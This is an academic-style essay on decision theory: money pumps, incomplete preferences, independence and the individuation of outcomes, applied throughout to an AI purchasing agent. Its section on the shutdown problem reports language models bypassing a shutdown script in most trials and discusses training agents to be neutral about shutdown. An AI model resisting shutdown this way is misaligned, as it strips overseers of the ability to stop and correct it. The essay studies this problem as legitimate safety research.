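Gustafsson tried to close this gap in 2010 by replacing the three options with three lotteries and applying a dominance principle from decision theory. Mongin calls this the most interesting attempt to date. But it uses a principle about gambles that the original broker story didn't need, so the argument for transitivity no longer depends on the loss alone.

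Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that Gustafsson assumes completeness when he defends the other three axioms. If no money pump supports completeness, his arguments for the other axioms are much weaker against an agent with incomplete preferences.

### A pump for preferential gaps

Suppose the firm fixes the buying agent's circular preferences, but the new version has a gap in its preferences instead. It has no preference between A, the cheap contract, and B, which keeps the old local supplier in business. It also has no preference between B and A-minus-a-credit, though it prefers A to A-minus-a-credit.

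Philosophers have long used small changes of this kind to argue that preferences can be incomplete, and some have worried that such cases make rational choice impossible. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, conclude that the cases need not rule out rational choice, and that they arguably threaten it only if the preference ranking is complete after all.

A broker can still try to profit. The agent holds A, and the broker offers to swap it for B for free. The broker then offers to swap B back for A for a fee of one credit. The agent may accept both offers. If it does, it ends up with A and one credit less, when it could have kept A without paying.

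An agent with circular preferences has to act against one of them to escape the pump. An agent with a gap may accept the second swap, but it can also turn it down, because it has no preference for it. Thornley generalises this escape into a policy of never choosing an option that the agent disprefers to one it turned down earlier. An agent that follows this policy and has passed up A refuses A-minus-a-credit and keeps B.

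The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards. Suppose the agent turns down X and moves on to a later choice between Y and Z. If it was looking ahead, it did so only because there is at least one of them, say Y, to which it does not prefer X. The policy rules out Z only if the agent prefers X to Z, and this conflicts with the agent's preferences only if it also prefers Z to Y. By transitivity, the agent would then prefer X to Y, which contradicts what we said about Y.

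Gustafsson's argument for completeness has to exclude policies of this sort, and does so with a principle called *decision-tree separability*. On this principle, the rational status of the options at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. When the agent holds B and the broker offers A minus a credit, it is irrelevant that the agent once held A. The agent has no preference between B and A minus a credit, so it may rationally take either, and may end up with A minus a credit when it could have kept A.

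Separability has some appeal. If two copies of the buying agent both held B and faced the same offer, it would be odd if it were irrational for one of them to accept merely because of a contract it had owned on Tuesday. But separability concerns which choices are permissible, and an agent still has to pick among those. Refusing the second swap is permissible by anyone's standard, so an agent that always refuses it, out of habit or because an engineer programmed it to, loses nothing and breaks no rule. Separability therefore shows at most that a rational agent with gaps *could* lose a credit, which is much weaker than the result for circles.

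Gustafsson also has a version of the pump that forces the loss. It adds a principle of precaution, roughly that an agent should stay out of situations in which it might make itself worse off and can't make itself better off. This seems too cautious for an agent that controls its own later choices, since it can enter the situation and then make the harmless choice.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings did much to spread the coherence argument in AI safety, disagreed with Thornley. He replied that if an agent can't compare two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction completes a profitable cycle, and the agent has no ground for objecting. He also cited the *complete class theorem*, according to which a policy avoids domination only if it maximises expected utility on some assignment of probabilities. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances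 and worse in none. Yudkowsky argued that together these amount to a coherence theorem of the kind that Thornley says doesn't exist.

The theorem doesn't help here because it assumes complete and transitive preferences. That leaves the argument about the trader, and an agent following Thornley's policy objects to some swaps. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) makes the same case formally, with theorems against John Wentworth and David Lorell's argument that preferential gaps lead agents to play strictly dominated strategies.

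Yudkowsky's other, better complaint is that a rock can't suffer a dominated outcome either, since it has no preferences, and nobody would conclude that coherence doesn't matter. He wanted an example of a capable agent that acts incoherently without being dominated. The buying agent with the gap is one, though a modest one. It will refuse A-minus-a-credit if it started with A and swapped it for B, but it may accept if it started with B. No single ranking of the contracts explains both choices, and neither choice leaves the agent with less than it could have had. Critics have correctly observed that after its first choice such an agent behaves much as if it had a complete ranking, but a different first choice would have led to a different apparent ranking.

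A stranger case from the same debate involves an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C with no further trades, it sometimes takes C. Now suppose that A costs a penny, and that taking C leads to two upgrades at a penny each, first to B and then to A. The agent foresees that it would buy both and end up two pence down, so it always pays the penny for A, in effect paying to avoid extra options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that the agent never settles for anything it disprefers to an available alternative. If Thornley's inclination is right, coherence requires more than avoiding dominated choices.

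Thornley also conceded that an advanced AI system may not know in advance what trades it will be offered. Without that knowledge, the same agent can take C first, buy the two upgrades as they come up, and end up two pence poorer than if it had taken A at the start. Assuming foresight is fair when we judge an agent's rationality, but less safe when we predict what a machine will lose in a market.

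### The argument applied to AI

Stephen Omohundro brought the money-pump argument into AI safety in 2007 and 2008, and Yudkowsky developed it in 2015 and 2019. Both used it to predict that a sufficiently capable system will act as if it maximises expected utility. Omohundro also argued that an AI system can modify itself more easily than a person can, because it is made of code. It would have an incentive to remove any preference that others could exploit, so it would tend to become coherent even if its makers had not made it so.

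In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) sets the argument out in three premises and rejects all of them. The premises are that a money pump can justify each of the four axioms, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, and that knowing that a system maximises expected utility is useful for predicting what it will do.

The first premise fails for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay one credit to avoid a one-in-ten risk of a supplier's collapse, and the same to avoid a one-in-a-million risk or any smaller one. That may be foolish, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because each payment buys the agent a slightly safer prospect. Bales is more hopeful than Thornley about the money pump for completeness, and suspects that it succeeds when the aim is to model a system's behaviour.

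The argument for the second premise is that developers will put enormous effort into making AI systems competent, that less competent systems will drop out of use, and that exploitable preferences make a system less competent. Bales doubts that developers would direct this effort at removing exploitable preferences. Company boards face fierce commercial pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The buying agent's preferences form a cycle in the same way, with price, delivery and warranty each counting as one vote. Presumably boards keep majority voting because nobody exploits these cycles, or because its advantages outweigh the damage.

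Immunity to this kind of exploitation is also less useful than it seems. A flaw in an agent's preferences causes no loss unless someone exploits it, and to do that a broker must know the agent's preferences, want to profit from them and have the right contracts to offer. A dishonest broker has easier methods, such as lying about a warranty. Bales points out that people who take advantage of others usually do it through false information, superior knowledge or threats, and an agent with perfectly coherent preferences is still vulnerable to all of these. Full coherence also takes effort that could have gone into detecting such lies, and fully maximising expected utility over detailed descriptions of the world is computationally intractable.

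The third premise fails because the theory doesn't specify what utilities an agent has. We can describe the buying agent that went round the circle and paid three credits as valuing B most at the first step, A at the second and C at the third, in which case it got what it wanted every time. Any behaviour maximises *some* utility function, so the prediction rules out no behaviour until we add an account of which utility functions AI systems are likely to have.

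Bales accepts that the pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push AI systems towards expected utility maximisation, most strongly in situations they often face or where exploitation is a serious risk. That seems about right, but it is a much weaker claim than the original one.

### Would the buying agent repair itself?

Self-repair is the part of the argument that gives the agent a motive of its own. Bales thinks it unclear whether we should expect AI systems to modify themselves in this way, and argues that an agent with circular preferences might not want a coherent successor. Suppose the original agent prefers C to A, but its successor prefers A to C. The successor will pay to have A instead of C, which makes things worse from the original agent's point of view.

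Suppose the buying agent could reverse its preference for C over A before the broker arrives. With the repair, it would swap C for B and B for A, then stop with A and 8 credits. Without the repair, it would end the first lap of the pump with C and 7 credits. Before any repair, the agent prefers C and 7 credits to A and 8 credits, since that is the trade it makes at the third step, so by its current preferences one lap of the pump is better than the repair.

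That changes if the broker keeps going. After two laps the agent has C and 4 credits, and after three it has C and 1. At some point the difference in credits will outweigh its preference for C over A. By its own preferences, it would also be better off refusing to deal with the broker and keeping C and all 10 credits. So an agent that considers self-repair may have a motive for it, depending on how long it expects the exploitation to last and what else it could do about it. If the circle is small and the broker appears only occasionally, it may be sensible for the agent to leave its preferences as they are and trade less.

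### Whose loss it is

The money pump shows that circular preferences can be expensive. Whether it also shows that the agent has a reason to give them up depends on the role the loss plays in the argument.

On a practical reading, there is a reason to avoid circular preferences because they lead to losing credits, which is bad. This reason is genuine, but it exists only when there are brokers to exploit the preferences. It is also a reason to do anything that stops the losses, and fixing the preferences is only one option. The buying agent could instead adopt a rule never to buy back a contract it has given up, or the firm could cap its spending on swaps.

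Above all, the loss has to matter to the agent. A professor who pays a corrupt dean $60 and ends up with the original job offer has lost money they could have spent on dinner. The buying agent has no use for credits. It is disposed to keep them, other things being equal, because the firm wanted a thrifty buyer, so the firm bears the loss when the agent wastes them.

Defenders of the pump reply that the agent ends up worse off *by its own preferences*, so nobody needs to tell it what to care about. This is the argument's main attraction, but the standard is unstable when preferences are circular. The agent prefers B with 9 credits to C with 10, A with 8 to B with 9, C with 7 to A with 8, and C with 10 to C with 7. These four preferences also form a circle. We call the result a loss because we give the fourth preference, for more credits with the same contract, a special standing over the other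 three. That is natural to do on the firm's behalf, but it isn't obvious that the agent must do the same, since it could also get rid of the larger circle by ceasing to care about credits.

A similar problem arises about what counts as the same outcome. One could say that the agent hasn't paid for nothing, because it now has C-after-trying-the-others, which it may prefer to plain C. Gustafsson rules this out with a principle that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. Without some such principle, no sequence of choices could ever count against anyone. But the money-pump argument then starts from a judgment about what it is rational to care about, and that judgment can be hard to make for a machine with alien goals.

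On the other reading, which many philosophers accept for money pumps, exploitability reveals a fault rather than creating it. Gustafsson points out that an agent that foresees what it would do later can sensibly pay to keep what it has, and that the argument is directed at the structure of preferences that puts the agent in that position. This explains why a buying agent with cyclic preferences is defective even if it never meets a broker. But the loss then no longer explains why the norm binds the agent. If cyclic preferences are irrational before anyone exploits them, we still have to ask why an agent should avoid irrationality.

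The argument from loss gives the firm a reason to do something about the circle wherever there are brokers. It gives the buying agent a reason only if keeping credits is one of the agent's own ends, and being built to keep them is not enough to make it one.

### Incompleteness by design

Some researchers now want to build agents with preferential gaps because of the *shutdown problem*, the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when asked, doesn't try to prevent or cause the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved that, under fairly standard assumptions, an agent will reliably try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. A buying agent that expected to sign better contracts next week would have this preference.

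Some evidence suggests that the worry is practical. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models bypassed the script between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling them to comply reduced the rate to 0 and 2 per cent in two of them, but only to 72 per cent in the third, Grok 4. Thorstad is unimpressed, partly because a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply.

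The theorems behind the worry all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes dropping this assumption. A *trajectory* is the whole course of an agent's operation up to shutdown. Under this proposal, the agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. It would care how well it buys boxes up to Friday if it runs until Friday, and up to Monday if it runs until Monday, but it would have no preference between a trajectory that ends on Friday and one that ends on Monday.

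Thornley argues that such an agent would not resist shutdown at random, because real choices only shift the odds of when shutdown happens. A competent agent treats every shutdown time as possible, so resisting makes a later shutdown more likely and allowing it makes an earlier one more likely. An agent with no preference among several outcomes will not give anything up to shift the odds among them. If an ice cream shop gives you a free flavour chosen by a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't slip the server a dollar to bias the wheel.

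Thornley works through an agent that cares only about paperclips and can spend one paperclip to make a late shutdown more likely:

| Option | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the values in the last column and resists shutdown. The agent with gaps compares the options one length at a time. Allowing shutdown is better if it comes early, by 1 to 0, and if it comes late, by 3 to 2, so the agent allows it. This argument applies only when resisting involves some loss by the agent's own standards.

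### Training an agent to have gaps

To produce these preferences, Thornley and others use a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same trajectory length. The agent plays many rounds in environments that look identical to it, and it can't remember which lengths it chose before. In each round, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, i is the number of the round, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. With two lengths and λ at 0.9, an agent that repeats its first choice in the second round gets about 95 per cent of the basic reward, while one that switches gets about 105 per cent. Since the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose the length at random and then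 collect all it can.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) first tested this on simple agents in one small gridworld, a board of squares with coins and a button that delays shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested neural networks and a language model on designs they had not met in training. It measured usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collected, given how long it chose to run before shutdown, and neutrality as the randomness of that choice. The language model scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. The two kinds of gridworld agent scored about 0.75 on both measures, and their usefulness was 11 and 18 per cent higher than that of agents with a conventional reward.

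Choosing randomly in a gridworld doesn't amount to being willing to be shut down. *Towards shutdownable agents*, a later account of the work, describes a more direct test, in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Training cut the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. The theory calls for an agent that never pays, and training brought these models about halfway to that goal.

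In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) would give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task, so that no amount of success at those tasks could outweigh it. This violates continuity, the one axiom whose violation nobody has shown to expose an agent to a true money pump. Benavoli and his coauthors want to allow incomplete preferences too, but for a different reason. When people must choose between answers they can't compare, their choices vary from day to day, and a system learning from those choices will mistake this incomparability for irrationality.

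Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance, and suggests looking at conditional preferences. For example, a dog that has picked up something disgusting would rather eat it but drops it when told to. The usefulness scores don't settle the safety tax objection, because they measure how well an agent does given the run length it chose, so an agent isn't penalized for passing up a longer run with more coins.

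### Would the agent have a reason to fill the gaps?

If incomplete preferences led to avoidable loss, an agent trained by Thornley's method would have a reason to complete them, and doing so could bring back the resistance to shutdown that the training had removed. In a simple money pump, the agent swaps a long trajectory with four coins for a short one with two, then swaps that for a long one with three. The agent can avoid the second swap by following a policy of never accepting an option it disprefers to one it has turned down. A broker would also struggle to make these offers, because they promise definite shutdown times, and a competent agent doesn't regard any shutdown time as certain. The agent instead chooses between different odds over the same possible lengths, and Thornley's fuller theory has it compare these options by adding up their expected utilities at each length. That ranks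 nearly all of them, so gaps in its preferences rarely appear.

The policy requires memory. Suppose the firm runs the buying agent as a series of short sessions that share no records. One session swaps A for B, and the next, unaware that the firm had A before, pays a credit to swap B for A. The firm has A again but one credit less, and neither session could have noticed the loss. The obvious remedy is a shared log of past trades. Ranking the local supplier against the cheap contract would also work, but it would settle a question the firm may have wanted to leave to a manager.

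The paperclip agent gets more paperclips at each run length by allowing shutdown, though its expected total is then 1.2 when it could have had 1.8. A critic could call this a loss even without a broker, but it is a loss only on a ranking that weighs longer runs against shorter ones, and the agent has no such ranking.

The agent also wouldn't want to acquire the ranking. Bales's point about successors applies more strongly here than it did to the circle. A version of the agent with complete preferences of the ordinary kind would give up a paperclip to resist shutdown. The present agent prefers not to, so it would regard that as a waste of paperclips. If its preferences give it any reasons, they give it a reason to leave the gaps in them unfilled.

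## What expected-utility theory requires of an agent

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem only describes agents that already satisfy its four axioms, which behave "as if" they were maximising expected utility, as Levine puts it. The original buying agent breaks one of the axioms, so the theorem gives it no reason to change. Someone who gives up on the argument from loss therefore can't use the theorem instead to show that this agent should maximise expected utility.

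### What the numbers measure

Philosophers disagree about what a utility function is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), formalists treat it as a convenient way to represent preferences, while realists think it measures something in the agent, such as the strength of its desires. For a formalist, "maximise your expected utility" means only "have preferences that satisfy the axioms, and act on them".

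A realist takes the instruction to mean that the agent should maximise the expected strength of the desires it satisfies, but the theorem doesn't support this. The repaired buying agent had utilities of 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. Suppose we could measure how strongly it wants each contract, and the readings were 10, 4 and 1. Offered a choice between B and an even chance of A or C, the agent takes B, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. But the average reading is 5.5 for the gamble and 4 for B, so the agent satisfies every axiom without maximising the expected strength of the desires it satisfies. We could describe it just as well as maximising the geometric mean of the readings, weighted by probability, which is about 3.2 for the gamble (the square root of 10 × 1) and 4 for B. This works for every gamble, because each reading is 10 raised to the power of the utility (rounded in B's case).

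The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) raises a general puzzle about expected-utility theory, which seems to require an agent both to have consistent preferences and to prefer the means to its ends. But there are many ways to be consistent, and perhaps some of them don't involve preferring the means to one's ends.

Any authority must therefore come from the axioms, but some of them have little. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, so it covers choices where nobody knows the odds. One of Savage's axioms implies that there are events of arbitrarily small probability. A buying agent that stores probabilities as whole percentages violates this axiom, and hardly anyone would call that irrational. Richard Jeffrey, who developed a rival theory, admitted that one of his own axioms "is there because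 we need it".

Philosophers also use such theorems to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Christensen (2001) points out in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* that this argument depends on connecting beliefs to preferences, and it isn't clear that preferences have any bearing on what one ought to believe.

### The Allais choices

Independence looks more like a real requirement of reason. If two options have the same result in some case, it seems that this case shouldn't affect the choice between them. In 1953 the French economist Allais described a pair of choices in which many sensible people let it do so. A ticket numbered from 1 to 100 decides the prize:

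| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| L2 | nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| L3 | £1 million | £1 million | nothing |
| L4 | nothing | £5 million | nothing |

Lottery L1 pays one million for certain, while L2 gives an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. L3 gives an 11 per cent chance of one million, and L4 a 10 per cent chance of five million. Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that most people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. They don't want to risk getting nothing when they could have a million for certain, but when they will probably get nothing anyway, an extra 1 per cent chance of nothing seems worth accepting for the larger prize.

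No utilities fit both preferences. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. If the agent maximises expected utility and prefers L1 to L2, then

u(1) > 0.89·u(1) + 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0), so 0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0).

If it prefers L4 to L3, then

0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0), so 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1).

These contradict each other whatever the utilities are, so valuing the second million less than the first can't explain the preferences. The preferences violate independence because L1 and L2 have the same prize in the last column, and so do L3 and L4. Without that column, the choice between L1 and L2 is the same as the choice between L3 and L4.

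The review of *Risk and Rationality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists three possible responses to preferences that seem to violate expected-utility theory: rejecting the theory, calling the preferences irrational, or redescribing the choices so that the theory allows them.

### Buchak's rule

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the theory. In her view, an agent needs an attitude to risk in addition to its utilities and probabilities. As Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, explains, we can think of a gamble as a guaranteed minimum plus a series of possible improvements. Expected-utility theory weights each improvement by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak first puts this probability through a risk function r, which never decreases and has r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. For prizes ordered from worst to best, the value of a gamble is

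u(x₁) + r(P(at least x₂))·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P(at least x₃))·[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

If r(p) = p, this is just expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement loses a larger share of its weight the less likely it is. The agent then values a gamble at the average result it would get by playing twice and keeping the worse prize.

The common preferences result if r(p) = p² and the utilities of nothing, one million and five million are 0, 1 and 1.5.

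| Lottery | Expected utility | Buchak's value |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.89 + 0.10 × 1.5 = 1.04 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.9851 |
| L3 | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| L4 | 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15 | 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.0150 |

An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities takes L2 and L4. An agent that follows Buchak's rule takes L1 and L4, as most people do.

Buchak has also proved a representation theorem, which shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy weaker axioms than those of expected-utility theory behaves as if it were maximising risk-weighted utility. If a representation theorem were enough to make a rule binding, Buchak's rule would bind agents too, even though it conflicts with the orthodox rule of maximising expected utility. She concludes that the dispute is about which axioms are correct constraints on preference.

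Making thousands of similar choices does not give a machine a decisive reason to reject Buchak's risk function. Suppose that utility is money saved, and that on each purchase a buying agent can save £1 for certain or take an even chance of saving £3. If r(p) = p² and the agent evaluates each purchase separately, the gamble is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so it always takes the pound. After a thousand purchases it has saved £1,000, when gambling every time would almost certainly have saved about £1,500. But an agent that can plan avoids this loss, because if it applies Buchak's rule to the thousand purchases together, it values a policy of gambling at about £1,473 and chooses to gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that arguments from long-run success have somewhat fallen out of favour.

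It is also difficult to decide what counts as a prize. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an outcome in decision theory settles everything the agent cares about. A million pounds doesn't, because the winner may spend it well or badly, so every "sure thing" is another gamble. On one natural way of filling in the details, Buchak's rule seeks risk in the Allais choices instead of avoiding it. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, answers critics of her treatment of these choices. The difficulty is less serious for a machine with a narrow job, because its engineer can stipulate that nothing matters after the contract is signed.

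### Choosing in stages

Defenders of independence argue that agents who violate it run into problems when they choose in stages. Suppose an official draws a ticket and first announces only whether its number is above 11. If it is, the agent receives £1 million. If it isn't, the agent chooses between £1 million for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of £5 million. Planning to take the certain million gives the agent the same chances of each prize as L1, and planning to gamble gives the same chances as L2.

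Before the draw, an agent using Buchak's rule with the figures above prefers the safe plan, by 1 to 0.9851. But if the number turns out to be 11 or lower, the safe million is still worth 1, while the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 1.5, or about 1.24. The agent can foresee that it will then gamble, so it would pay a fee beforehand to remove the later choice. If the fee lowers its utility by 0.01, it gets 0.99, which is better than 0.9851. It ends up with a million minus the fee whichever ticket comes up, when it could have kept the whole million by sticking to its plan.

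Someone with the Allais preferences might instead take the safe million at the later stage. When tickets above 11 pay nothing, that person's preference reverses, because they favour the plan to gamble (equivalent to L4) beforehand but the safe million afterwards. Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that, in general, agents who don't maximise expected utility will be either inconsistent or non-consequentialist over time.

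Edward McClennen replies that the agent should be *resolute*, choosing the best plan at the start and then carrying it out, even if it would choose differently at the later stage without a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the options with Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and then sail home. A naive Ulysses sails to the sirens unrestrained and stays on their island forever. A sophisticated Ulysses foresees this and has himself tied to the mast. A resolute Ulysses would sail past unrestrained and keep going. Likewise, a resolute agent in the lottery takes the safe million as planned and never pays the fee.

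McClennen thereby rejects decision-tree separability, since he lets the earlier plan bear on the later choice. Thornley's policy for agents with preferential gaps also rejects it, but never requires an agent to act against its preferences. Resolute choice seems to require this of an agent, since it must turn down a gamble it values at 1.24 in favour of a prize it values at 1. McClennen can say that the plan changes what the agent prefers when the time comes. The critic will ask why it should, once the plan has served its purpose. David Gauthier's revised idea of maximisation raises the same issue about keeping agreements.

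The fact that resolute agents do better gives an agent a reason to *become* resolute if it can. But that reason may no longer apply when the agent has to turn down the gamble, so pointing this out isn't enough of a reply.

This matters less for a machine. An engineer can have the buying agent store a plan and execute it without reopening the question. Strictly speaking, such an agent is precommitted rather than resolute, but it pays nothing to precommit. It avoids the fee without obeying independence and without any strength of will. It does lose some flexibility. A useful buyer must still revise its plan when a supplier goes bankrupt, so it must be able to tell unexpected news from a situation it planned for. If the case for independence is only that violating it leads to fees, a machine that can make this distinction can easily avoid the fees while still violating independence. If the case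 is that separability is a requirement of reason in itself, we still need to explain why an agent should comply with it.

### Maurice and the division of outcomes

One can also defend expected-utility theory by describing the Allais prizes differently. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than getting nothing when no certain million was on offer, because it comes with regret. If we count these as two different outcomes, the common preferences no longer violate independence. As with the money pump, though, redescribing the outcomes can make any preferences fit the theory.

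John Broome's argument about this concerns a man called Maurice, and Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs it in detail. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This looks like a circle. Maurice replies that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is cowardly, whereas staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is not. So there are two ways of staying at home, and his ranking is

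home (rather than Rome) > Rome > mountaineering > home (rather than mountaineering),

which is perfectly transitive.

Sometimes a reply like this is clearly right. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest picks a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. Given a choice between the two apples, though, the guest takes the small one to be polite, which isn't irrational.

If we may divide outcomes as finely as we like, we can label each option with the alternative the agent turned down for it. In a series of pairwise choices, each labelled outcome then appears in only one comparison. Transitivity links a preference between X and Y to a preference between Y and Z, so it applies only when the same outcome appears in two comparisons. The axiom therefore rules out nothing an agent could do in such choices.

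Broome offers two remedies. The first treats two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other, which is much the same principle that Gustafsson uses to protect the money pump. The second allows outcomes to be divided in any way but requires indifference between them when nothing about them justifies a preference. If cowardice doesn't matter, staying at home is either a single outcome for Maurice or two outcomes between which he must be indifferent, and in both cases his preferences are circular again.

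Both remedies require a judgment about what is worth caring about. That is awkward for *moderate Humeans*, who hold, in the spirit of David Hume, that an agent may prefer anything to anything as long as its preferences are consistent. Broome argues that they must give up this position and accept either that reason rules out some preferences in themselves, or that it places no constraint on the preferences an agent can act on.

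The dilemma may also undermine the separation of structural from substantive rationality. If Broome is right, we can't tell whether an agent's preferences are transitive until we decide which differences between outcomes may rationally matter to it.

### Hampton against the theory

The philosopher Jean Hampton thought that expected-utility theory fails altogether as a theory of reason. *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason* (Hampton 1994) distinguishes two ideas of what the theory is for. Gauthier sees it as a precise version of the view that reason serves only to find means to our ends. Savage's work suggests instead that it describes the form of good reasoning and isn't about means and ends.

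Her chapter *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (1998) examines the most promising version of the instrumental idea, as an account of how to satisfy one preference when we have many. She argues that even this version fails. People regularly violate the axioms, and some violations seem so reasonable that they are hard to treat as mistakes. Her deeper objection is that the theory is "too consequentialist". Under it, the value of a gamble depends only on how good and how likely its outcomes are, so the theory cannot accommodate someone who also cares about how the good and bad outcomes are spread, as people with the Allais preferences seem to.

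The usual answer to such complaints is that outcomes can include whatever matters to the agent. If someone objects to lying, for example, we can count "and I lied" as part of every outcome of a lie. This makes the theory less narrowly consequentialist, but only by dividing outcomes more finely. That raises Broome's problem, so the two objections are more damaging together than either is alone.

Hampton also argues, in *The Authority of Reason*, that we can't make sense of instrumental reasons without appealing to objective authority. Suppose someone tells the buying agent that it ought to avoid circles only because they get in the way of its goals. If Hampton is right, this advice relies on the norm that one ought to take the means to one's goals, and the authority of that norm doesn't come from the goals themselves.

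### Dreier's defence

James Dreier defended decision theory as a theory of practical rationality in 1996, largely because he was sympathetic to the Humean view. If no end is irrational on its own, then most rational requirements on action will concern whether an agent's preferences are coherent, which is the subject of decision theory. Dreier therefore needed to answer Broome without telling people what to care about.

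Dreier proposes asking Maurice what he cares about. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences are circular, or noticed but doesn't care which trip he turns down by staying at home, his preferences are irrational. If he does care, they may be rational. The test is whether he would prefer staying at home, when Rome is the only trip offered, over going mountaineering. He can never face this choice, because once mountaineering is available, staying at home means turning it down. But he can still have this preference, and it would show that he cares which trip he turns down.

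Mamou thinks that this test gives the wrong results. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for another reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She is indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, so she fails the test, although her choices seem just as reasonable as his. Dreier could extend the test to every such preference, but then an agent would have to examine many impossible choices before it could call itself rational.

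Mamou's own answer is that decision theory starts from a description of the choice that is supposed to include everything relevant to the agent, so Maurice can't claim that both descriptions of his options are complete. A separate theory of representation has to determine which one is, so Broome's argument doesn't refute moderate Humeanism as a view within decision theory. This division of labour seems right, but it doesn't resolve the problem Broome raised about the authority of transitivity. Until somebody supplies the theory of representation, Maurice can satisfy transitivity by choosing his description.

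Dreier's approach is still more attractive for people, despite Mauricette. We usually know whether we care about looking cowardly, and it would be presumptuous for a philosopher to say that we mustn't care.

### Who divides the outcomes for a machine?

For an artificial agent, the engineer might decide what counts as a distinct outcome. The buying agent's records list each contract's price, delivery and warranty, but not the contract it turned down. On that description, C is the same outcome whether the alternative was A or B, and the agent's preferences are circular. If an engineer added a column for the rejected contract and outcomes were divided accordingly, the same choices would satisfy transitivity. It is hard to believe that adding a database column could be enough to satisfy a requirement of reason.

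An outside interpreter who looks for the simplest description that fits the agent's behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose we say that the agent wants to sign a contract that beats the rejected one on as many criteria as possible. In every choice between two of the three contracts, one wins on two criteria and the other on one, and the agent always picks the one that wins on two. Under this description, the agent always maximises and has no circular preferences, and the description is about as simple as the program itself. The description also covers a choice among all three contracts. Each scores three wins in total against the other two, so the agent is indifferent and may sign any of them.

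The firm would reject this description because it wants good boxes at a good price and doesn't care what the agent turned down to get them. But that is the firm's standard, not the agent's. Broome would appeal to a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone in particular wants, and ask whether it can be rational to care about outscoring a rejected contract. This would be a strange thing for a human buyer to care about. We may be less confident that it is irrational for a machine, but transitivity doesn't constrain the agent unless we rule out some preferences of this kind.

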